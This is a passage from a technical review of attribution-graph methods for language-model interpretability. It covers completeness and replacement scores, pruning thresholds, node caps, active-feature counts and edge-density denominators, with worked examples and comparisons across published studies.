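A high score means less than its name suggests, because any path that avoids error nodes counts as explained, even if it contains no features. For example, attention heads can carry a token's embedding straight to a logit, and that edge counts in full. A set of transcoders that always output zero would therefore score above zero on any prompt with such direct edges.

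### The completeness score

The replacement score is strict because one error input near the end of a path spoils everything before it. The completeness score looks at nodes one at a time. For each node it takes the share of input that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, with each node weighted by its influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{t} \text{influence}(t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_{t} \text{influence}(t)}$$

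Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and the logit Y has a weight of 1. In the example, F1 and F3 have no error inputs, F2 gets a quarter of its input from R, and Y gets a tenth:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.9}{0.7 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1} = \frac{2.55}{2.7} \approx 0.94$$

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit". The arithmetic shows how much more. The numerator falls short of the denominator by 0.15, which is exactly R's influence score, because that score is also a sum of targets' scores times error shares. The denominator is 2.7, the average path length. This holds for any graph with the definition above, so

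$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{replacement}}{\text{average path length}}$$

where the average includes paths from error nodes. Both scores start from the same quantity of error. The replacement score subtracts it from 1 directly, and completeness first divides it by the number of steps. Completeness can never be lower than replacement, and the gap widens as paths get longer. A graph with a replacement score of only 0.5 and an average path of five edges has a completeness of 0.9.

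The sum above includes only nodes that have inputs. Verbal definitions tend to refer to the incoming edges of "all nodes" without specifying how to treat token and error nodes, which have none. A program could assign these nodes an error share of zero and count them as complete, which would add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the example, giving 3.55 / 3.7 = 0.96. The effect is larger when paths are short. A graph with a replacement score of 0.6 and an average path of two edges would score 0.80 without these nodes and 0.87 with them. Hanna and colleagues list graph.py as the file that computes influence in circuit-tracer, so readers comparing its completeness scores with another tool's can check the denominator there.

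### One name for several quantities

The website Neuronpedia lets users select features from a graph and group them, then reports the two scores for the selection. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines these versions of the scores so that only features in a group count toward them. Influence that passes through an ungrouped feature lowers the scores, even though the transcoder captured that feature. The scores therefore measure both how much of the graph someone has labelled and how good the transcoders are.

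Suppose a researcher selects F1 and F3 in the example and ignores F2. If F2 counts as an error, the replacement score falls from 0.85 to 0.70 and completeness from 0.94 to 0.88. Ameisen and colleagues treat pruned nodes this way when they score a pruned graph. But if software deletes F2 and renormalises the remaining inputs, F1 supplies all of F3's input and the replacement score rises to 0.90. Omitting the same node can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether the node is counted as an error or deleted. The same problem arises when a graph has reached the cap on feature nodes.

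The meaning of an error node can change too. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) build graphs for whole conversations. They train a sparse autoencoder on the average activation over each speaker's turn, so a graph has nodes per turn and layer instead of per token and layer, and they assess it using completeness and replacement. Their autoencoder reconstructs turn averages with a normalised error of 0.097. On individual tokens, which it was not designed for, the error is 1.799, higher than the 1 that always outputting zero would give. If the error nodes hold only what is missing from the average, they leave out the detail that averaging removed, and a replacement score of 0.8 on such a graph applies to a coarser object than the same score on a graph with a node for each token.

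### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared dictionaries by computing both scores, before any pruning, on 260 prompts taken from ordinary text. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a great deal, with diminishing returns.

To illustrate the difference, they give example graphs from the 18-layer model for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The table lists the graphs' scores beside the average path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues report for a different prompt, the analogy about Copenhagen. All four graphs use dictionaries of 10 million features. The implied path lengths are rough calculations from the two scores.

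| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement | Implied path length | Path length on the analogy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder have almost equal completeness scores, each accounting for close to four fifths of the input to a typical node when nodes are weighted by influence. But the PLT graph traces little more than a third of the output back to the prompt, compared with three fifths for the CLT graph.

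Compounding can account for this. If every node received a share $c$ of its input from non-error nodes, and every path from a token had $n$ edges, then a fraction $c^n$ of the influence would trace back to the tokens. Setting $0.80^n = 0.61$ gives $n \approx 2.2$, and setting $0.78^n = 0.37$ gives $n \approx 4.0$. These are only estimates, because real graphs have paths of many lengths and nodes with very different error shares. Still, they are close to the path lengths measured on the other prompt, and they suggest that the CLT's replacement score is higher mostly because its paths have fewer steps at which to lose influence, and hardly at all because it explains each step better.

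### What a short path means

The CLT may have fewer steps because it describes the model more accurately or because of how it is built. Ameisen and colleagues trace much of the difference to amplification, which they connect with the exponential growth of the residual stream's length with depth in many models. Heimersheim and Turner reported this growth in GPT-2 and other open models, and Ameisen and colleagues also see it in their 18-layer model.

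Each sublayer rescales the residual stream before using it. A vector that layer 3 adds keeps its size while the stream grows, so after rescaling it makes up a smaller share of each later layer's input. Later layers have to write the information again to keep it usable. Each rewrite adds an edge to the path in a PLT graph, while a CLT graph can show all the rewrites as a single edge.

The short version is better for many purposes. Repeating "Copenhagen" in seven layers is not really seven steps of reasoning, and a reader of the PLT graph would have to recognise the repetition and merge the nodes by hand. A long chain is also more likely to need a feature that the dictionary lacks. That link then becomes an error node, and the reader cannot trace the path any further back. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking, and a CLT reduces the risk.

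But the CLT would produce the short path whether or not the intermediate steps mattered in the original model. It is trained to reconstruct MLP outputs with few active features, which favors a single feature that writes to many layers over a chain of features. If the original model does alternate between Copenhagen and Denmark, as in the PLT graph for the analogy prompt, then the average of 2.3 edges undercounts its steps, and part of the higher replacement score comes from leaving them out. If the alternation is a by-product of training a separate transcoder for each layer, the average of 3.7 is an overcount. The path lengths don't show which is right, because both are counts of steps in a replacement model. For the same reason, 2.3 can't be taken as the number of steps the language model takes, and comparing graphs built with different kinds of transcoder doesn't establish that one prompt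 needs more reasoning than another.

### Comparing scores across studies

Published scores vary widely even among CLTs. *CLT-Forge*, a library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One of its example graphs, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. These figures are well above the "telephone" graph's replacement score of 0.61 and completeness of 0.80, but they don't show that the transcoders are better, because the models and prompts are different.

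By the formula that links the scores, the *CLT-Forge* replacement score of 0.8 and completeness score of 0.95 imply an average path of about four edges, compared with about two for the "telephone" graph. Either the CLT graphs in *CLT-Forge* have much longer paths, or its completeness score includes nodes without inputs, which would bring the implied length down to about three. The published values are too approximate to determine which explanation is right. The replacement score is safer to compare because its definition leaves less room for choices about which nodes to count.

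Ameisen and colleagues use these metrics to track whether their dictionaries are improving and to flag prompts on which the method does badly. They say they do not treat the metrics as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". Letting more features be active on each token can raise the replacement score by reducing reconstruction error, but it makes the graph harder to read. Comparing two dictionaries therefore requires their L0 values as well as their scores.

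Perfect scores would not show that the transcoders compute the same function as the model. If the transcoders reconstructed every MLP output on a prompt exactly, all the error nodes would be zero and both scores would be 1. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and would then reconstruct the outputs inaccurately on unfamiliar inputs.

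## How thresholds decide which nodes and edges remain

Software prunes a graph before showing it, deleting the nodes and edges with the least influence to make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges, and several later studies use the same procedure with different settings. The number of nodes left after pruning depends on those settings as well as on the model and the prompt.

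### Removing nodes

The software ranks the nodes from the highest influence score to the lowest and adds up the scores down the list. Dividing each running total by the sum of all the scores gives a cumulative share. The software keeps nodes as long as this share does not exceed the node threshold, which is 0.8 by default. For the seven-node example, the ranking looks like this:

| Node | Influence score | Running total | Cumulative share |
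|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| E1 | 0.525 | 2.025 | 0.75 |
| E2 | 0.325 | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| F2 | 0.2 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| R | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.00 |

F3, F1 and E1 stay. E2 would bring the share to 0.87, so the software deletes it along with F2 and R.

The table omits the logit Y because pruning has to treat it separately. Influence scores measure effects on logits, so Y itself scores 0 and would come last. The pseudocode Ameisen and colleagues published doesn't exempt logit nodes, so taken literally it would delete them at any threshold below 1. A working program has to keep them whatever their score.

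Sources differ on whether to keep E2, the node at which the share crosses the threshold. The published pseudocode drops it, so the remaining nodes hold at most 80% of the total, and only 75% in the example. *DifFRACT*, which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which would include E2. In the documentation for the circuit-tracer library, Hanna and colleagues describe the setting as keeping nodes "with cumulative influence >= threshold". Taken literally, this would keep the lowest-ranked nodes and delete the highest-ranked ones, so they presumably mean the smallest set that reaches the threshold. Keeping or dropping this one node makes little difference in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

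Exempting a whole type of node can matter much more. *DifFRACT* never prunes error nodes, because they show how much the transcoders missed, and it leaves them out of the ranking. In the example, the total is then 2.55, and F3, F1 and E1 together reach 79.4%, just short of the threshold. E2 therefore stays, as does the error node R, leaving six of the seven nodes. At the same threshold of 0.8, the published pseudocode leaves four if Y is exempt. The circuit-tracer documentation doesn't list any exempt types, so this too has to be checked in graph.py.

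### Removing edges

After deleting nodes, the software recalculates all the shares and influence scores for the smaller graph. It then scores each edge by multiplying the source's share of the target's input by the target's influence:

$$\text{score}(s\to t) = A_{ts}\cdot \text{influence}(t)$$

For this step, a logit's influence is its probability, which the example sets to 1. An edge scores highly if it supplies much of its target's input and the target matters to the output. The software ranks the edges by score and keeps enough of the top ones to reach the edge threshold, 0.98 by default. Here the pseudocode does keep the edge that crosses the threshold, and any tied with it.

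Four edges remain in the example. E1 is now the only input to F1, and F1 is the only input to F3. Y receives 8 from F3 and 1 from F1, so their shares of Y's input are 0.89 and 0.11.

| Edge | Share of target's input | Target's influence | Edge score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 to F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| F1 to F3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| F3 to Y | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
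| F1 to Y | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

All four edges survive at 0.98. At 0.95 the first three are enough, and the graph becomes a single chain from E1 to Y.

Because of the recalculation, the edge threshold applies to what remains after the node step, and the smaller graph looks more complete than it is. E1's influence has risen from 0.525 to 1, so a reader would conclude that the whole answer comes from one token. The graph no longer shows the other token or the feature that inhibits F3.

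Most edges are removed when the nodes they connect are removed. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though this varies with prompt length. If the number of edges is proportional to the square of the number of nodes, removing nine tenths of the nodes cuts the edges by a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of about 5 for the edge threshold. By this rough estimate, the edge threshold removes four fifths of the remaining edges, which together hold only 2% of the total edge score.

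Edge pruning can also leave a node with no connections. The pseudocode does not specify whether such a node stays in the graph, so two implementations may report different node counts.

### What the 80% is a share of

A threshold of 0.8 refers to 80% of the summed node scores, which does not mean that the graph explains 80% of the output. The sum counts each path once for every node on it. When pruning deletes one node, it breaks every path through that node, but the other nodes on those paths still count toward the 80%. Ameisen and colleagues interpret their thresholds as the percentage of influence on the logits that pruning removes, but only "very roughly speaking".

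The example shows how much the possible readings differ. The table compares the graph before and after node pruning at 0.8. Deleted nodes count as errors in the completeness and replacement scores.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summed influence scores | 1 | 0.75 |
| Completeness score | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Replacement score | 0.85 | 0.525 |
| Share of Y's value that comes from its remaining direct inputs | 1 | 0.9 |

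Y loses only R's direct contribution, which is 1 out of 10. But the only unbroken paths start at E1, and they carry 52.5% of the influence on Y. If software deleted the nodes and renormalised instead of counting them as errors, both scores would be a perfect 1, because no error nodes would remain.

If a threshold deletes nodes that hold a share $r$ of the total score, it can cut off at most a share $rL$ of the influence, where $L$ is the average path length. The scores of all nodes sum to $L$, so paths lose $rL$ nodes on average, and the share of influence carried by paths that lose at least one node can't exceed that average. In the example the limit is 0.25 × 2.7 = 0.675, and the actual share is 0.475.

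The limit rises with path length. In the graphs of the Copenhagen analogy, paths average 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If pruning deletes nodes with 20% of the summed scores, it could break paths that carry up to about 46% of the influence in the cross-layer graph and up to 74% in the per-layer graph. The real losses are probably lower because the deleted nodes tend to lie on the same weak paths. Even so, a threshold of 0.8 may remove more of the influence from a per-layer graph than from a cross-layer one, so using the same threshold for both does not guarantee equal losses.

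### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of one prompt at four node thresholds. The prompt is another acronym, for the International Advanced Security Group.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The number of nodes changes almost ninefold over this range, while completeness falls by a third. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, whereas going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12. The graph evidently has a few influential nodes and many weak ones, and the threshold mostly determines how many of the weak ones remain. The default setting would delete more than three quarters of the nodes kept at 0.95.

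If two teams used the same model and transcoder, but one set a threshold of 0.9 and the other 0.8, the first would report two and a half times as many nodes for this prompt. A difference of that size between two prompts would look like a substantial finding. Other prompts may have longer or shorter tails, so no fixed factor converts counts from one threshold to another.

The prompt has at least seven tokens, so at 17 error nodes per token there would be at least 119 error nodes. The graph has only 55 nodes in total, so Ameisen and colleagues must have either pruned error nodes or left them out of the count.

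The theory gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.8 over 0.9. Ameisen and colleagues write that their choice of thresholds "is arbitrary", and that they made it by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to interpret. That is reasonable for a viewer but a weaker basis for a measurement, because a person looking for the main steps in a graph can ignore the less influential nodes and edges, while a count includes all those that the threshold keeps.

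### Cut-offs on individual weights

A simpler rule, used in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, deletes every edge whose absolute weight $|A_{s\to t}|$ is below a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. In the seven-node example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1.5 deletes the four edges of weight 1 and keeps the other five. The inhibitor F2 stays in the graph, with its input from E2 and its edge to F3, whereas the cumulative rule deletes it.

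How many edges an absolute cut-off keeps depends on the scale of the weights. If every weight in the example were twice as large, none would fall below 1.5 and all nine edges would stay, although the relative strength of every connection would be the same. A cumulative threshold would keep the same nodes and edges, since it uses only shares. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, a prompt that activates features more strongly will tend to have more edges for that reason alone. The absolute cut-off is also applied to each edge separately, so it keeps a strong edge into a feature that has no effect on the output.

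Even a very small cut-off can remove a noticeable amount of a feature's total input. *DifFRACT* builds each graph backwards from one feature in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], instead of from an output token, and discards every contribution below 0.001. There are so many of these tiny contributions that, without them, the edges into the target feature no longer add up exactly to its pre-activation minus a constant. The median gap is 6.5% for features in the part of the model that processes the image and 4.2% for those in the part that processes the text, and the largest gaps are close to 30%. Numerical rounding can explain very little of this, since repeating four of the traces at higher precision changed the gap by at most 0.35 percentage points.

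A cut-off can also be relative to the output. *ADAG* (2026), an automated pipeline for describing attribution graphs, uses MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. It starts from the sum of the top logits and keeps a neuron only if its attribution exceeds a set fraction of that sum. This adjusts the cut-off to the scale of the output, but the number of nodes still depends on how many neurons individually exceed it. Suppose 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.1% of the output. A cut-off of 1% would delete all of them, while a cumulative threshold of 80% would keep 800.

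### Caps on the number of nodes

A cap, such as circuit-tracer's default of 7,500 feature nodes, limits the graph's size before any threshold applies. *DifFRACT* allows 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Its software then merges the contributions of the remaining untraced features into extra error nodes, so a reader can see how much the cap left out. This isn't possible when software drops those features.

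The backward-pass budget affects the node count even after pruning. *DifFRACT* includes a test on 30 target features in which only the budget changed and the thresholds stayed the same. The pruned graphs averaged 317 nodes with 500 backward passes and 652 with 1,500. A larger budget brings in more weak features, which add to the total influence, so it takes more nodes to reach 80% of that total.

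The larger graphs had twice as many nodes but were only slightly better at predicting the effects of switching features off in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.66. Most of the extra nodes therefore seem to add little.

### The same threshold on different distributions

A cumulative threshold fixes the share of total influence to keep, so the number of nodes kept depends on how evenly the influence is spread. In a graph of 100 nodes with equal scores, an 80% threshold keeps 80 nodes. If ten of the 100 nodes instead hold 70% of the influence and the other 90 share the rest equally, the same threshold keeps those ten and 30 of the others, or 40 in all.

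*DifFRACT* reports pruning results for 86 graphs of FLUX.1[schnell], a model that processes image and text in two streams that exchange information through attention. Of the 86 target features, 51 are in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. The software first builds a graph with a separate node for each feature at each position in the image or prompt. It then merges the nodes of the same feature at different positions, and finally prunes the graph with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The table gives medians.

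| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, image targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Going by the medians, pruning keeps 34% of the merged nodes and 6% of the edges for image targets, compared with 49% and 15% for text targets. *DifFRACT* attributes the difference to a few image features having most of the influence in their stream, while influence in the text stream is spread over more features. The percentages are consistent with this explanation, although image and text targets also differ in other ways, such as how many positions a feature covers.

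The graphs for image targets have two and a half times as many nodes as those for text targets before merging, but fewer than two thirds as many after pruning. A researcher using node counts from these 86 graphs to compare the complexity of the features' causes could therefore conclude that either image features or text features have more complex causes, depending on the stage chosen.

Every merged graph (middle row) has between 704 and 1,032 nodes, close to the budget of 1,000 backward passes, so the node count mainly reflects that cap. The graphs differ much in size only after pruning, when the node count largely reflects how concentrated the influence is.

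*DifFRACT* also applies its thresholds to each stream separately. Image features dominate in the deep layers and text features in the early ones, so a single ranking could delete all of one stream's nodes in some layers, even if they took part in the computation. But separate thresholds usually keep more nodes than a single one, and never fewer. Any set of nodes that covers 80% of each stream also covers 80% of the two combined, and a single ranking would find the smallest set that covers 80% of the two combined.

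### Several selections in a row

Many studies select nodes more than once. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, sort features into labelled groups by testing how they respond to related prompts. They generate graphs through Neuronpedia with a node threshold of 0.8, an edge threshold of 0.85 and a cap of 5,000 feature nodes. The graphs typically have 600 to 5,000 nodes. They then select the nodes that make up 95% of each graph's cumulative influence, which leaves 200 to 700 features for their large-scale experiments.

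The 0.95 threshold in this procedure applies to nodes that have already passed a threshold of 0.8. If the scores stay the same, the remaining nodes account for about 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the original total, which neither threshold shows on its own. This 0.95 is therefore not comparable to the 0.95 in the acronym example.

A high threshold keeps most of a graph if it is cumulative, but deletes most of it if it is an absolute cut-off. Birardi and Paulo call their cumulative edge threshold of 0.85 high, but it deletes more edges than the usual 0.98.

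For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo's graph has 1,182 features after selection by cumulative influence. Their method places 458 of these in eight labelled groups. A manually annotated graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. The number of features involved in the answer "Austin" therefore depends on the stage at which they are counted. The grouping also uses thresholds, such as how consistently a feature must respond to the same word, and Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that they did not test how sensitive their results are to those settings.

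### Making counts comparable

The studies that use cumulative thresholds mostly agree on 80% for nodes but differ on edges.

| Source | Node threshold | Edge threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Hanna and colleagues, library defaults | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| *DifFRACT* | 0.8 in each stream | 0.98 in each stream |
| *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | 0.8 | 0.95 |
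| Birardi and Paulo | 0.8, then 0.95 of the remainder | 0.85 |

Settings can vary even within a single paper. The multilingual study's methods section describes pruning to 80% of the effect on the output, but the paper also shows French, English and German graphs pruned at 50%. At 50%, the published rule would reduce the seven-node example to F3 and the logit, with no tokens left. Settings also vary in public collections. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site, where they can change the generation and pruning settings. Comparing the sizes of downloaded graphs therefore requires checking the settings of each one or regenerating them all with the same settings.

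For a reader to compare node or edge counts between papers, each paper has to report:

- the transcoders, their L0 and the length of the prompts, which together determine how many features there are to begin with;
- the cap on nodes or backward passes, and how many graphs reached it;
- the type and value of every threshold, in the order in which the software applied them;
- which types of node were exempt, and whether the count includes tokens, error nodes and logits;
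- whether the software merged nodes across positions or recalculated influence between steps;
- the stage at which the count was taken, with the count before pruning beside it.

Readers need the same information to interpret edge density, the subject of the next section, because pruning changes the number of both edges and nodes.

Complete reporting shows only whether two counts are comparable, not how to convert one into the other. Counts at several thresholds would help, since a difference between two groups of prompts that appears at 0.8 but disappears at 0.9 is probably due to the shape of the tail. Publishing each graph's full list of influence scores before pruning would be better still, because anyone could then compute the node count at the threshold another study used. The list would contain a few thousand numbers, which is small compared with the graph.

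## What active-feature counts and edge density measure

A high count of active features suggests that a prompt needed a lot of computation, and a high edge density suggests that the parts of that computation were closely connected. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which uses both statistics to predict reasoning errors, treats the node count after pruning as a coarse measure of complexity and suggests that low density may indicate a breakdown in the flow of information. However, both statistics also depend on prompt length, the transcoders and the thresholds, which can easily affect them more than any difference in the model's computation does.

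### Three counts with the same name

"The number of active features" can mean three things, depending on the stage at which somebody counts.

| Name used here | What it counts | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | All (feature, token position) pairs with non-zero activation | Prompt length and L0 |
| Capped count | The pairs that the software keeps while building the graph | The cap, if the full count exceeds it |
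| Pruned count | The feature nodes left after pruning | The threshold and how concentrated the influence is |

The full active-feature count measures how many dictionary entries the transcoders used to describe the MLP outputs at every token. Computing it takes one run of the model and its transcoders and doesn't require a graph. A feature that responds to a comma early in the prompt adds one to the count, the same as the feature that produces the answer.

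The pruned count measures how many features it takes to cover a set share of the influence on a chosen output. Two graphs built from the same prompt, one for the output "basketball" and one for "football", have the same full count but usually different pruned counts.

The capped count provides little information once graphs reach the cap. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this by allowing 100,000 feature nodes for prompts of 8 to 20 tokens. A 20-token prompt would need to average more than 5,000 active features per token to exceed that limit, while circuit-tracer's default of 7,500 allows an average of only 375.

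### Length, layers and dictionary

If $n_{\ell,c}$ is the number of features active at layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, the full count for a prompt of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers is

$$N_{\text{full}} = \sum_{c=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} n_{\ell,c} \approx T \times \text{L0}$$

where L0 covers the whole stack of layers. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, which has an L0 of 88, a ten-token prompt has about 880 active pairs and a forty-token prompt about 3,520. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an L0 of 235, which gives about 2,350 pairs for ten tokens.

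L0 also depends on the sparsity penalty the researchers chose, so a 2.7 times higher L0 doesn't show that Haiku does 2.7 times as much computation per token. Haiku's CLT uses more features per token but has nearly twice the reconstruction error, so it describes a smaller share of the MLP outputs.

The number of layers affects the active-feature count most with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). If each transcoder has 50 active features per token, an 18-layer model has 900 per token and a 36-layer model has 1,800. A concept that the model amplifies over seven layers adds seven nodes to a PLT graph, but may add only one to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph.

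Dividing the full count by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length. If two prompts have the same length and use the same JumpReLU transcoders, any remaining difference reflects the text, because these transcoders activate every feature that passes its threshold, however many there are. A high count may mean that a token involves many concepts, or that the dictionary lacks a feature for one concept and represents it with several others. The count may be low because the text is simple, or because the dictionary has few features for it and the error nodes account for what those features miss. The replacement score can help distinguish these cases.

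With TopK transcoders, the full count gives almost no information about the text, because nearly every token has $k$ active features in each layer. The count is therefore always close to its maximum of $k \times L \times T$.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses TopK transcoders with $k = 128$ for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so one token can have 128 × 32 = 4,096 active features. The full count is about 409,600 if the prompt and the reasoning so far total 100 tokens, and about 819,200 if they total 200, whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

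The study also caps its graphs at 4,096 feature nodes, the same number as the maximum for a single token. The cap keeps 1% of the active pairs at 100 tokens and 0.5% at 200. The study's list of statistics includes both a total number of active features and the number left after pruning. If the total comes from before the cap, it mostly measures length, and if it comes from after the cap, it is nearly constant. (The list also includes the number of error nodes after pruning, under the name "residual stream nodes", although the main text mentions only tokens, features and logits as nodes.)

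### One concept, several features

The number of active features can differ from the number of concepts because a dictionary can divide one concept among several narrower features. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

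Splitting affects the count for a single prompt only if several of the narrower features fire on the same word. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "during" in historical contexts and another for "during" in medical ones. A prompt about a war activates the first and a prompt about surgery activates the second, so each prompt has one active "during" feature, just as it would with a single general one. But in the acronym prompt, three features that respond to different cases and contexts all fire on the word "Digital". These three nodes have positive edges to the same later nodes and represent a single fact, that the word begins with D.

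A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily produce higher counts, because training penalises every active feature. In the 18-layer model, L0 stayed roughly constant as the CLT grew, while the reconstruction error fell. Two dictionaries of different sizes can therefore give similar counts for a prompt but divide its concepts differently.

A related effect, feature absorption, can lower the active-feature count. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that does not fire for New York or Los Angeles because narrower features cover those cities. A prompt about New York then activates only the narrow feature, whereas in a dictionary without absorption it might activate the general one too.

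Splitting has a larger effect when researchers pool many prompts. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model, although only 88 are active on an average token. Some of this variety must come from the arithmetic, since different sums involve different digits. But a dictionary that divided the same arithmetic more finely would give a higher total, so we can't treat 2,931 as the number of parts in the model's method of addition.

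A transcoder can also split one of the model's own neurons into several features. Shabalin and Piotrowski show a neuron in Gemma 3 4B that two transcoder features match equally well. The features' activation curves look like shifted copies of the neuron's. When that neuron fires, a transcoder graph may gain two nodes where a neuron graph gains one.

### Counting groups instead of features

Ameisen and colleagues work around splitting by grouping features with the same role on a prompt into supernodes. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. In the acronym graph, the supernode for saying a word with D in the first position has six features and the one for A in the second position has one, so these seven nodes form two supernodes.

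Grouping features requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but found no automated method that covered all the groupings they needed. The right grouping also depends on the question. Features for Texas and Oklahoma could form one group in a graph about geography in general, but need to be separate if the answer depends on which state is involved.

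Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the task with a pipeline that writes a description of each feature and then uses GPT-5 mini to sort the descriptions into groups. They tested it on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated, and varied how many of the most influential features they gave GPT-5 mini. The table gives averages per graph.

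| Features available for grouping | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| All, about 585 | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| All, without the final revision | 250.1 | 11.1 |
| Human annotation | 33.7 | 6.6 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of grouped features rises almost eightfold, but the number of groups rises by only 17%, so the number of groups depends much less on the cut-off. Some of this stability comes from the instructions, which tell the model to form its groups from the top 50 features and only rarely create new ones for the rest. The final revision also merges similar groups, and without it there are a third more groups. The figures don't establish that these prompts involve about eight concepts.

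A small number of features may be enough to find the main steps of a computation. Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas. A node threshold of 0.4 left only 40 to 80 features per graph, but 99 of the 100 graphs still included features for the intermediate state or country.

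On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo report that the 458 features their automated method groups reach a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, while the 21 in the human annotation reach 0.70 and 0.30. The automated version has about 22 times as many features, but its completeness is less than a fifth higher.

Grouping can also introduce cycles. For example, putting all the Copenhagen features of the PLT analogy graph in one group and all the Denmark features in another creates edges in both directions between the groups. With cycles, the series used to calculate influence no longer ends after a fixed number of terms, and the possible range of edge density changes.

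### Edge density and its denominators

Edge density is the number of edges present divided by the number possible. For a directed graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the usual formula is

$$D = \frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator counts two possible edges between each pair of nodes, one in each direction. An attribution graph without groups has no cycles, so each pair can have at most one edge. Its density by this formula can't exceed 0.5, so some people would divide by $n(n-1)/2$ instead.

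Even that denominator includes edges that can't exist, such as one between two features in the same layer. The strictest denominator includes only the pairs that layer order, token order and node type allow.

The seven-node example has nine of its 17 allowed edges. The table gives its density with each denominator for the full graph, after node pruning at 0.8, and after also applying an edge threshold of 0.95.

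| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Divided by $n(n-1)$ | Divided by $n(n-1)/2$ | Divided by allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 9 | 9/42 = 0.21 | 9/21 = 0.43 | 9/17 = 0.53 |
| After node pruning | 4 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| With edge threshold 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The same graph can therefore have a density of 0.21 or 0.53 depending on the denominator, so readers need to know the denominators to compare two published densities. The rest of this section divides by $n(n-1)$.

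Density also depends on whether the software removes nodes that have no edges. With the absolute cut-off from *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* set to 1.5, the example graph keeps five edges and the error node R loses all of its connections. The density is 5/42 = 0.12 if R stays in the graph and 5/30 = 0.17 if the software removes it.

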